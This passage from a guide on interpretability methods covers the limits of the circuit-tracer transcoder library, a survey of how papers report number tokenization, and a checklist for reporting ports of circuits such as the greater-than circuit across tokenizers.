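The circuit-tracer library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) doesn't need a pair of clean and corrupted prompts. It replaces the MLPs' activations with features from separately trained models called transcoders, then computes how strongly each feature affects other features and the output. The user can set that output to the difference between two logits, as in the indirect object task. But the method keeps the attention patterns fixed, so its circuits often don't show why a head attends to one name and not the other, which is what the S-inhibition heads mainly influence. It also needs transcoders for the target model. Interventions use position numbers, so the user has to work out a setting such as "layer 8, position 3" again for each tokenizer.

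### What a paper should report

Many papers leave out basic facts about tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different splits without mentioning the difference. They chose papers by words in the titles and didn't focus on circuits, so the share among circuit papers may differ. They recommend reporting the split as routinely as a model's size and architecture.

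A port needs more detail than that. The table lists what a reader would need to judge one, with entries from the greater-than example.

| Report | In the greater-than port |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer version and start-of-text setting | For both models |
| Changed and fixed variables | Last two digits changed, century fixed |
| One complete pair, token by token | 1738 and 1701 in both tokenizers |
| How the answer splits | One token in GPT-2, two in the target |
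| Prompts left after each filter | 97 endings, then 80, then 71 |
| Task scores before patching | Clean and both corruptions, in both models |
| Patching method | Direction, positions, baseline, software version and weight settings |
| All four experiments | Original and rebuilt prompts on each model, with the variation between draws |

If one of the four experiments wasn't possible, the paper should explain why and report the target model's score on the original prompts. Researchers should also publish the prompts with their token numbers and role positions, because a later version of the tokenizer may add a start-of-text token or split the same sentence differently.
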